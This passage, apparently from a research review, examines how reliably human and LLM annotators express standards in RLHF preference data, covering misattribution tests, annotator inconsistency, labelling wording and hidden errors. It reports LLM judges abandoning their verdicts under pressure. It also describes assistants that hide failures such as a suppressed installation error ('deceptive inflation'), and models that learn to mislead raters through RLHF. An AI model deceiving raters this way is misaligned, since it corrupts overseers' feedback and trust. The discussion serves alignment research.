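Wu also tested fifteen LLM judges, the language models that often replace annotators, on 200 pairs. Each model first chose a response and gave its reasons. Wu then thanked it for preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

This test was easier than the one people took, because the model could reread its earlier answer in the conversation. When Wu asked for only a choice in the first step, without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models detected the misattribution almost every time with or without their earlier reasons, so they were probably looking again at the responses themselves.

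Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but called the other response much better and suggested that the model reconsider, without offering an argument or pointing to a flaw in the chosen response. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A model that changes its verdict this readily isn't showing that it holds a standard, even if it justifies the new verdict fluently. The same models might also give in when someone identifies a real error, but only comparing the two cases would show whether the error made any difference.

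Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small, so the rates may not hold for current judges. Wu also reports that models accepted misattribution more often when their initial preference was weak. But the study counted a preference as weak when it disagreed with the human label, which is at best an indirect measure of the model's confidence.

### Justifying a judgement without causing it

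Someone can accept nearly all of these findings and still believe that people hold the standards they invoke. As PhilPapers' *rule following* explains, a rule in Wittgenstein's sense can help to produce and explain an action, and it can also be a standard that the action meets or fails to meet. An action can meet a standard that did not help to produce it. For example, a mathematician may guess a theorem because it resembles another one and find the proof a month later. The proof shows that she was right, although it does not explain why she made the guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about values, arguing that reasons can justify what people do even if they seldom cause it, and that an AI system could try to infer the justified grounds for a choice.

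Wu counts parts of the answer in the Lucifer example as errors, but the detail that the participant praised was correct, since Venus is the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant's mistake was to think that this detail explained the choice. In the example with the list of steps, only the rejected response contained such a list. If clear steps are a merit, the participant's justification is a reason to think that the original click was wrong, at least on that point.

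Except for the interviews about taboos, the experiments did not test whether people would give up a judgement when shown that it broke their own standard. Such a test would show people both responses again, name the standard, and ask them to judge again. Until someone runs it, people who fail to notice a swap may hold the standard firmly or not hold it at all.

The drawback of this defence is that if people can readily find something good to say about either response, we learn little from their having a reason. The reason has to favour one response over the other, and people have to be willing to apply it when it goes against their choice.

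A more serious difficulty is that the reward model learns from people's clicks, and clicks have causes. If a standard only justified judgements and never influenced them, reports would agree with it only by luck. Separating justification from causation therefore protects the standard, but it weakens the case that a reward model could learn the standard from people's choices.

A standard can influence a choice without the person being conscious of it at the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people can store the results of earlier evaluations as habits, then act on them without going through their values again. An editor who has corrected overclaims for twenty years may react to "proves" before she thinks of any rule. Experiments on single choices cannot rule out this influence, because the learning took place long before. A better test would be to change only the strength of a claim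 and see whether her choices change.

### Preferences as evidence of a role's standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this relation between preferences and reasons to reinterpret annotation. Annotators usually don't compare responses as the people who will use them. They answer questions such as how well a response follows its instructions, so their choices are "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. A vegetarian can similarly judge which of two carving knives is better without wanting either. Annotators' preferences likewise derive from standards for what an assistant should do, and training should use those preferences as evidence of the standards.

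The standards for an AI system depend on its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant, in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, does not presume to know exactly what a person wants, leaves hard personal choices to that person, and may refuse to harm others. What developers learn from feedback therefore depends heavily on the question they ask. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, which is good evidence of what they enjoy but poor evidence of whether an assistant should write such stories. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) endorses this interpretation of annotators' judgements and adds that preference data do not update as users and the world change.

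This view explains how a click can be mistaken, which the dispositional account could not. But it does not show that clicks are good evidence of accuracy, because they are evidence of accuracy only if they vary with it. Raters told to judge accuracy may still click according to tone, and their clicks would then be evidence of tone instead.

The other difficulty is that people disagree about what the standards are. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* documents this in the design of well-known projects. InstructGPT's researchers said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected contractors partly for agreement with their judgements. Anthropic's researchers, who collected the dataset that Wu later used, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. An annotator told to ensure that responses are harmless may not know whether to apply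 company policy, the community's view or her own. The paper suggests that such unclear instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement between Wu's participants and the original annotators could have the same source.

Agreement among most annotators does not settle whose standard is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model that learns from their verdicts will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving priority to the people the harm would affect most. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that a group's norms can encode exclusion or domination, so an accurate description of them does not determine which norms should govern an AI system.

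Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. If these stakeholders cannot actually agree, developers could use the norms they would hypothetically agree to. Different groups could also run different systems where a system has little effect on outsiders. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) instead proposes starting from a non-negotiable floor that overrides many actual preferences, with room for variety above it. But someone has to decide what the floor includes, and people can disagree about that too.

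A standard can exist despite this kind of disagreement. People who argue about whether an answer is harmful assume that one of them is wrong about what is harmful. People also disagree more about some claims than others. A tabloid editor and a medical editor might argue about whether a study of forty patients justifies "lowers", but neither is likely to defend "proves". A reward model could learn the part they agree on, provided their clicks reflect it.

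## How consistent people's judgements of model responses are

Suppose the editor picks the cautious paragraph on Monday and the confident one on Thursday, though neither has changed. Her picks give a reward model conflicting evidence about her standard. Two editors who disagree with each other, by contrast, may both have settled standards if each would make the same pick every day.

Most published figures on annotation measure how much people disagree with each other. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists several from earlier work: annotators agreed on 73–77% of comparisons between summaries, 63% of those for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% of those between pieces of music. These numbers do not show how often a person would repeat her own choice, which researchers can learn only by asking her again, perhaps after some time or with a different wording,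 order or medium. Such repeats test the choice itself, unlike the swapped-choice experiments.

People can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two chatbot answers were in meaning on a five-point scale. In 24 repeats, with the answers in reverse order and at least a dozen other items in between, people gave the same rating 19 times and never moved by more than one point. Different people's ratings of the same pair were more than one point apart in 18.5% of comparisons. Each person may have had a steady idea of "similar in meaning" that others did not share. But the sample is tiny, and rating similarity is not the same as judging which answer is better.

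### Where inconsistent answers come from

Ghafouri and colleagues take three explanations of unreliable answers from psychology and survey research. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) studied the answers that the same Americans gave to political questions in successive surveys. According to the biographical entry *Philip Converse*, answers on some issues looked almost random over two and four years, and Converse named such views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay. The answers typically matched about as well after four years as after two, whereas they would have matched less well after four if people had been gradually changing their minds. To explain this, Converse proposed that some people held a fixed opinion and the rest guessed each time.

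Guessing is more common than it looks. If 40% of people guess both times they are asked a yes-or-no question, about half of them will give the same answer twice by chance, so only about 20% of people will appear inconsistent.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Paul Slovic. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein described preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but assign a higher numerical value to the one they rejected. People also decide differently about a treatment depending on whether it is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference may still draw on real standards. An editor who thinks of accuracy on Monday and readability on Thursday may sincerely hold both standards throughout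 and only weigh them differently.

The third explanation is a measurement artifact, which comes from the rating process rather than the person's view of the answer. For example, an annotator may misunderstand the scale or skip the text. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's question. The 1 is sensible, but the 47 suggests the annotator had not read the reply.

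### Scoring nearly the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers matched items by the similarity of their prompts and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of the 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of the 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

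Both counts include differences that a careful judge could defend. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies, and a consistent judge can give different replies different scores. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers judged one request to be more harmful. For example, they considered it more invasive to ask what personal details a school records about its pupils than to ask how it records grades. About 106 of the 240 large differences were on these four pairs and went in the direction expected from the definitions in the paper's appendix, as a consistent judge's scores would.

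The other three pairs of requests give cleaner evidence about wording, because a researcher judged that both versions asked for the same thing. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases, or 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Differences this large occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor requests and 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied. The differences for the software questions went in both directions and left the averages almost equal, at 48 and 49, but one reactor wording averaged 80 and the other 65. However, only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen differences that the researcher did not.

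To test the effect of time alone, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. They then read each pair and decided what best explained the difference in scores.

| Explanation | Pairs of 44 | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
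| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's statement | 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 pairs because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and left out every identical repeat with closer scores. They acknowledge that such a sample cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general, so the 57% figure is not a rate for all annotations. The pairs are also not independent, since the three scores for "Hello" can form three pairs by themselves.

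Most of the pairs also had little to do with values. Eighteen concerned pleasantries such as greetings and thanks, eight concerned factual questions, and only four concerned contested values. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all the pleasantries and seven of the factual pairs as non-attitudes, but none of the others. They consider this evidence that their categories capture a real distinction, but the pattern largely follows from their method, because the classification depended partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content.

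The factual pairs also show how a preference differs from a standard. One annotator scored an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt, at 89 and then at 15. The researchers call this a non-attitude because few people have strong views about geocaching. But someone without a strong view can still be wrong about whether the explanation is accurate, so the 15 was a mistake if the score was supposed to reflect accuracy.

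### What changes when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result concerns majority votes. They report that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. This result does not rest on repeated items. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme:

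inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same annotator's scores

A value near 1 means an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The average annotator's value was below 1, so most people's scores varied less within a theme than across unrelated prompts.

This measure can be misleading because requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a plea for support to something plainly dangerous. An annotator who scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 has a variance of 1,170, while one who scores all five 90 has a variance of zero. If their scores are equally spread out overall, the second annotator counts as more consistent under the formula, although the first may have read the requests more carefully.

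The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgements tend to be more permissive, whereas symmetrical noise would leave the average unchanged. But the gap might also arise because people who draw distinctions within a theme find more of its requests acceptable. The gap does not show which group is closer to the right standard for harm.

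An appendix reports simulated votes by five annotators at a time. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. A random half would presumably reverse some close votes too, so the result is better evidence that close verdicts depend on who votes than that filtering annotators by consistency improves them. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

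### Close calls

Studies of moral judgement have tested more directly whether people give the same answer when asked again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the information. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time when one patient was plainly the better candidate, and 12% to 14% of the time in three controversial cases. In one of the controversial cases, one patient would gain 25 years of life, while the other would gain 20 but had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards.

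If a person's answers are independent, a departure rate of 14% means they will answer differently on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.24).

Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. In all three controversial cases, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. When prompted to confirm each choice, they went back and revised it in fewer than 2% of trials. People changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. The model predicts this pattern because it gives patients with similar scores nearly even odds of being chosen. So a person whose answers vary may still have standards, several of which nearly balance.

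The 99% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from cases where nearly everyone agreed and few considerations favoured the other option. The editor's two paragraphs are more like the controversial cases, since one is easier to read and the other is better supported.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The researchers argue that these changes are not just random noise, because they correlate with the difficulty of the case, the number of factors people weigh and how long they take. The correlation with difficulty is weak evidence on its own, since ordinary Bradley-Terry noise also causes more changes in close cases.

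The better evidence is that people's priorities appeared to shift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some people relied increasingly on the factor they considered most important. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Their earlier choices are better evidence of their standards if they were tired, and their later ones are if they were learning. The researchers acknowledge that the choices alone are not enough to tell which it was.

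The closest comparable test for chatbot responses is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called the response "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

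People were evidently not just guessing, since guessing would have produced agreement of at most 50%. Some of the changes may have been mild, because a later verdict of "about the same" counted as a change. But the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, so agreement might be lower for pairs that are more alike. The kidney studies would lead us to expect the gap between strong and slight preferences, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

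### Order and medium

The order of two responses can influence how people judge them. Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people score pairs of replies to 100 PRISM prompts, presented one after the other as text or as recordings of a synthetic voice. In both formats, people tended to score the second reply higher. Varying the order stops this from favouring one reply on average, but it doesn't remove the effect from any single choice, and it makes annotators who saw different orders disagree more.

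Readers and listeners, who were different people, favoured the same response, by average score, for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of this disagreement would have arisen even if both groups had read the responses, because the scores were not fully reliable. Broukhim and colleagues estimate the reliability of one reader's score at 0.24, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation comes from differences between the responses. Averaging about nine readers raised it to 0.74.

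The medium did have some effect beyond this disagreement, but the direction varied from prompt to prompt. Part of the reason may be that listening and reading bring different standards to mind. When explaining their choices, listeners more often used words such as "user" and "help", while readers more often mentioned "detail". This is only suggestive, because explanations can be poor evidence of what caused a choice. Testing it would require the same people to judge the same replies in both media, with enough time in between to forget their first answers.

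### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against attributing annotators' inconsistency to inattention. If inattention were the cause, clearer tasks and better screening would remove most of the inconsistency. They report that it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that it varies with wording and subject. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

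The kidney studies support this reply for difficult choices, where people took longer over their unusual answers. The reply is less convincing for greetings. Someone who scores a good "Hi there!" at 10 may have moved the slider carelessly or compared the greeting with a warmer one she had just seen. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they cannot observe what annotators were thinking, and that different causes can produce identical scores. The cause still matters in practice, because reading more carefully helps only if the annotator has an opinion to report.

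A more technical objection is that the inconsistencies are real but can be handled statistically. For instance, a reward model could include a reliability parameter for each annotator and an adjustment for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this can help. If someone chooses a response in 75% of contexts, she may have a weak preference for it, and training on that preference can be reasonable. But the same 75% could come from someone who responds to the wording, or from a mixture of people who care and people who guess. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should keep the weak preference, rewrite the question if answers depend on its wording, and discard or downweight the guesses.

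Their other reply is that standard noise models handle systematic errors in one direction poorly. This is true, but a richer model could include a parameter for how permissive each annotator is. It would still need other evidence to establish whether the permissive or the strict annotators are right. It would also need annotators' repeat judgements of the same response, which most preference datasets lack.

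Collecting such data need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats, and calculate that a 5% repetition rate would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Rewording some of the repeated items would help distinguish guessing from sensitivity to wording.

### Consistently applying the wrong standard

An annotator can judge repeated items with perfect consistency and still apply the wrong standard. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive" and a third as "actionable". Suppose the developers want answers that people can act on. An annotator who always rewards the most informative answer may make the same choices whatever the order or wording, but those choices reflect a genuine preference for information rather than the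 standard the developers meant to ask about.

Psychologists distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. An editor who picks the confident paragraph every time is reliable but always breaks her own rule. If she picks it only 70% of the time, she is less reliable but follows her rule more often. If the most consistent annotators share a bias, removing the inconsistent ones could therefore make the data less valid.

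Averaging over more annotators has the same limit. A reliability of 0.74 for nine readers means that another nine would probably give similar average scores, but this could happen because all of them share a taste for confident prose.

Finding such errors requires other evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, and testing whether groups of annotators interpret the same item differently. If all the annotators misread a criterion in the same way, these methods will reveal it only if the researchers compare that reading with what they meant by the word. For a standard such as accuracy, researchers can also check judgements against answers whose errors they already know. If the editor misses the same overclaim on Monday and on Thursday, the judgements are consistent, and only a check of this kind will reveal the mistake.

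## Standards that reports leave out

An editor may miss the same overclaim on Monday and on Thursday because she was asked only which paragraph was easier to follow. She may never have seen the trial report, and so not known how few patients took part. Or she may have read that there were forty patients and still been persuaded by the confident prose.

The editor's rule goes unrecorded in every case, but the remedies differ. A researcher could find the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the editor switches her pick when the researcher asks which paragraph is better supported, the original question was the problem. If she switches only after reading the trial report, she lacked information. If she switches when a colleague points to a sentence she already had in front of her, she had overlooked it or given it too little weight.

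### Asking about features and asking about rules

Annotators mostly judge what designers ask them to judge. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare RLHF to survey research and point out that designers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour. Designers choose which criteria to ask about, and according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all. A standard missing from the instructions affects the data only if annotators apply it anyway. Designers also cannot ask in advance about criteria that people discover only while grading.

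The wording of the question matters even when the criteria stay the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four fictional codes, each with three features that put an item in violation.

| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations from feature questions |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | Shows a lot of skin; has text or images; includes short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
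| School meals | High in sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 people labelled every item in each of two ways. Some people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Others read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

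The questions about features produced more violations than the single verdicts did under all four codes, though the two methods should agree because one feature is enough to break a code. Part of this gap may arise because errors add up across features. Someone who wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time will put a harmless item in violation about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), while someone who gives a single verdict can make only one error. But people also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often when nobody had mentioned a rule, which this accumulation of errors does not explain.

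The two groups' labels differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of the comments, which could be due to chance, because a test at the usual 5% threshold can give false positives for up to 5% of items.

Context does not fully explain the gap. People who read the code had more of it, and a skirt may seem short for the office but not for a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office or school, but the gap remained under all four codes. The added context made no significant difference to people's answers for meals and dogs, and for comments it raised the share of items with different labels to about 10%. Whether people gave their verdict before or after assessing the features also made no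 difference.

It is less clear which labels show the standard. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when judging violations, because a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong description is only inaccurate. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability p that a skirt counts as short. If a false accusation costs A and a missed violation costs M, accusing has the lower expected cost when

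(1 − p) × A < p × M, which means p > A / (A + M)

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is two-thirds. A person who puts the probability at 60% would then say that the skirt is short but does not break the dress code. Both answers would be sincere and based on the same view of the skirt.

On this account, the direct verdicts combine a standard for skirts with a standard for when to accuse someone. A developer who wants a model to enforce the code as people would should train it on the verdicts, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend. But the code as written makes no allowance for doubt, so a school that wanted to apply it literally might prefer the feature labels. The study could not show which answer people would give up if their own two answers conflicted, because different people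 gave the two kinds of answer.

Models trained on feature labels predicted people's verdicts less accurately than models trained on verdicts, and more often flagged violations where people found none. Switching to feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between condemning an act and responding to it. People judged 73% of 450 everyday scenarios morally wrong, yet they expected strangers who observed such acts to do nothing 60% of the time. Six language models predicted too much condemnation and intervention. A reward learned only from ratings of wrongness would also omit people's standards for when to step in.

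Asking annotators about a standard can also make their overall scores reflect it more. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, some annotators checked responses for particular errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the score. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error, which the researchers attribute to priming. Some of the difference would probably have appeared without priming, because a person's scores are likely to agree better with their own error marks than with someone else's.

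### Breaches the annotator cannot see

An error that leaves no visible sign cannot lower a rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models annotators who see only part of what an AI system did. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the true value of each run with its apparent value, the average value of everything the annotator thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. Two runs that look the same to her have the same apparent value, whatever happened out of sight. Giving the reward model a full log does not solve this problem if the annotator never saw it, because her choices cannot reflect what only the log shows.

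In one published example, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error message if the installation fails. Suppose the annotator values a failure with a visible error at −2, a failure with a hidden error at −4, and no attempt at 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, she values the empty log at −0.4, 1.6 higher than the visible failure. She will then choose the run with the hidden error about 83% of the time, although she would think it worse if she knew what had happened. Her choices would favour the run with the visible error only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of the 83% more precise.

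The opposite mistake can occur if the annotator tends to read silence as a skipped step. An assistant that installed everything correctly may then fill the log with detail she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they use the term "deceptive inflation" for making a run look better than it is. They prove that if the annotator's observations are fully determined by what happened, and training on them leads to behaviour she doesn't really want, the system will show at least one of these two problems when compared with an ideal system.

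The proof assumes an annotator with stable values who prefers whichever run she expects to be worth more, so the result does not depend on annotators being hasty or favouring confident prose. Developers could partly correct for the problem if they knew what she believed about events she could not see. In four small simulations, training that took those beliefs into account found the best behaviour three times (once by luck, in the researchers' view), while standard training never did. Outside a simulation, such beliefs are hard to determine. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do significantly affect the preferences they report, and that simple interventions change those beliefs.

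Computer code is one example, since a program can read well but fail when run. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a platform that runs the two programs being compared before people vote. They cited earlier studies in which people often misjudged code they had only read, and found that most language models judged code more reliably when they had the results of running it.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a more extreme result. On hard programming problems, AI annotators preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one only 26% to 42% of the time. Two of them, which had scored 31% and 38%, reached 71% and 72% when they could run the code. If the annotators had only lacked information, they should have scored near 50% without running it. They apparently did worse because they liked the style of GPT-4, which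 had written the incorrect solutions. When annotators cannot tell which answer is correct, they may choose based on whatever else they notice.

Whether annotators notice factual errors depends partly on what they know. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a sample of 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, a user picked the option with the most mistakes. But another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing a model until it made something up. The sample is too small to show how often users miss errors, but it suggests that a panel of comics experts and a panel of ordinary users could hold the same standard of accuracy and report it quite differently.

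Some breaches become visible only later. A shopper who rates a chatbot straight after their conversation does not yet know whether the product it recommended will suit her. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen an outcome, which can be simulated. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) shows how much hindsight can matter when language models judge an agent's actions. In one household task, the agent had to open a microwave before it could heat a mug. A judge that had only the earlier steps gave opening the microwave a score of 0.20. Adding only the immediate result of opening the door lowered the score to 0.18, so a little more information does not always improve the judgment. The score rose to 0.66 once the record included the heating, and to 0.76 with the whole record.

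Training can also make errors harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF on both of its tasks, question answering and programming. An early sample may therefore underestimate how many errors annotators will miss later.

### Breaches that other features outweigh

Sometimes an annotator could find the error but judges the response by something more noticeable. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google when marking errors. Yet they marked far fewer responses as factually wrong than the researchers did when checking a sample themselves.

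| Tone of the responses | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The exact rates are uncertain, since the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each tone and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But unless those labels are badly wrong, the more assertive responses did not contain fewer errors, so a difference in true error rates cannot explain why the crowdworkers found fewer.

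Factual errors also had little effect on overall quality scores. One group of people marked errors, another scored the same responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller effects. People may still care about accuracy. If crowdworkers miss most factual errors, their marks are a poor measure of where the errors are, and a poorly measured cause usually looks weaker in a regression than it is. The people who gave the scores had probably missed many of the same errors, so they could not penalise them.

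The models in that study date from 2023, but later research also finds that people rely on surface features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and described the mental effort of the task as overwhelming. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly. When researchers added hedges to all of an AI's incorrect statements and to no others, people accepted 34% of the incorrect statements instead of 59%. Acceptance of the correct statements did not change significantly. Hedges based on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, which also fell on some correct statements, had no significant effect.

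Tone can help people apply a standard of accuracy, as long as confident statements are more likely to be true. An annotator who trusts confident writing is using a rule of thumb that works with honest experts but fails with a model that writes everything in the same confident tone. This does not show whether reward models learn the same rule.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes hidden errors and distracting features with a single formula. It draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine their options only as far as the effort seems worthwhile. The log-odds of choosing one response over another are

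default + attention × difference

The difference is how much better one response is than the other by the intended standard, as a person would judge it after taking in everything relevant. Attention multiplies this difference and so determines how strongly it affects the rater's choice. The default covers influences that do not depend on the difference, such as the responses' order or format.

Suppose the cautious paragraph about the drug trial is better by 2, but the other paragraph's confident tone contributes a default of −1.25. If the editor's attention is 0.2, the log-odds of her picking the cautious paragraph are −0.85, so she picks it 30% of the time. If her attention rises to 1 while her standard and taste stay the same, the log-odds become 0.75 and she picks it 68% of the time.

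The formula also shows why a nearly even split is ambiguous. A difference of 0.4 with attention at 1 and a difference of 4 with attention at 0.1 both give log-odds of 0.4, or a 60% chance of choosing the better response. Xing calls the first comparison hard because it is close and the second hard because the difference is hidden. The Bradley-Terry model gives a small difference in quality in both cases, which is a serious mistake if the hidden difference is a dangerous error in otherwise good advice. Halving attention also roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to establish which response is better, and no number is enough if attention is zero.

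When people notice some differences more easily than others, the reward model can even reverse the correct ranking of two responses. Suppose responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 by the intended standard, and B's advantage over C is by far the easiest to notice. People might choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B above A because B beats C more often than A does.

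The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average. Uneven attention would cause such an excess, but so would pooling votes from different people on different prompts, as Xing acknowledges.

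A second dataset measured the judging process more directly. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Some were six times as sensitive as others to the same difference. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest, so they contained information about the size of the difference that individual choices did not.

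Xing suggests that annotation platforms could release decision times to help distinguish close calls from hidden differences. This may work when an annotator senses that something is wrong and struggles to find it. It seems less likely to reveal a false statistic in a fluent answer, because an annotator who suspects nothing has no reason to slow down, and her quick choice would look like an easy one.

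## What fitting a reward does with inconsistent reports

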